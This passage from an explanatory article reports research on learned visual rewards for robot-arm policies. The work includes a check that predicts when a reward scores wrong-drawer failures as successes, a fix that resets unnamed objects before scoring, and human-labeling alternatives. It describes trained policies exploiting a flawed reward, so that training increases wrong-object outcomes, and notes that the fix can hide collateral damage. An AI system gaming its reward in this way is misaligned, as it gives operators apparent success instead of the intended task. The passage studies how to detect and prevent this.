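The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training one policy took 5,040. It was correct in all nine studies on the two tasks, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. It also flagged the problem on video of the physical arm, where the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its runs.

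But the check covers only outcomes that somebody has defined and that the starting policy already produces. If the arm never touches the upper drawer before training, there is nothing to score. Brief collisions weren't among the three labels, though a team could add "success with a collision" as a fourth. If the reward model misses the collision, these runs will score about as high as clean successes, and by the same rule, training should make both more common.

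### Putting the other drawer back

Once the check has flagged a reward, training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues instead changed the video that Robometer scores. After each simulated run, their program restores the saved scene for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new video shows that drawer in its starting position, and the run no longer looks like a success.

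On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points, while the rate of wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on the new reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often as the originals.

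Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy succeeded 88 times out of 512, but in 85 of those successes it had moved another drawer at least that far. Training with the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

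The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore saved scenes and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It can also hide damage. If an arm knocks over a second can while carrying the one it was told to move, the program stands the second can up again before Robometer scores the video, so the reward can't penalize the knock. The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object, but preventing side effects requires a separate penalty or constraint.

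### What people could still add

When a physical robot has no simulator, a person can label the outcomes for the check by watching videos. At 10 seconds each, 512 videos would take about 85 minutes. Labeling every practice run for a single policy would take 14 hours, the kind of work visual reward models are meant to avoid.

A few hundred labels might also be enough to train a better reward for one task. Luo and colleagues fitted a small success classifier to 384 runs labeled by the simulator, including runs from policies that had trained on learned rewards. They then used the classifier as the reward to train further from a different drawer policy, which raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training from the same policy with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two rewards worked no better than the classifier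 alone. A person could provide similar labels, since it is easy to see which drawer opened, but the researchers didn't test that.

Comparisons could address the same fault if people saw pairs with one success and one wrong-drawer failure. With the starting policy's outcomes, only about 5% of random pairs would fit that description (2 × 0.172 × 0.141), or about 34 out of 700 comparisons. A program could instead look for pairs of runs that both score highly but end with different objects moved, and ask a person which run followed the instruction.

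People could also compare two successful runs for gentleness or side effects, which Robometer's automatic labels don't cover. With full video, a second camera and contact readings, they could notice contacts that happen between Robometer's eight frames.
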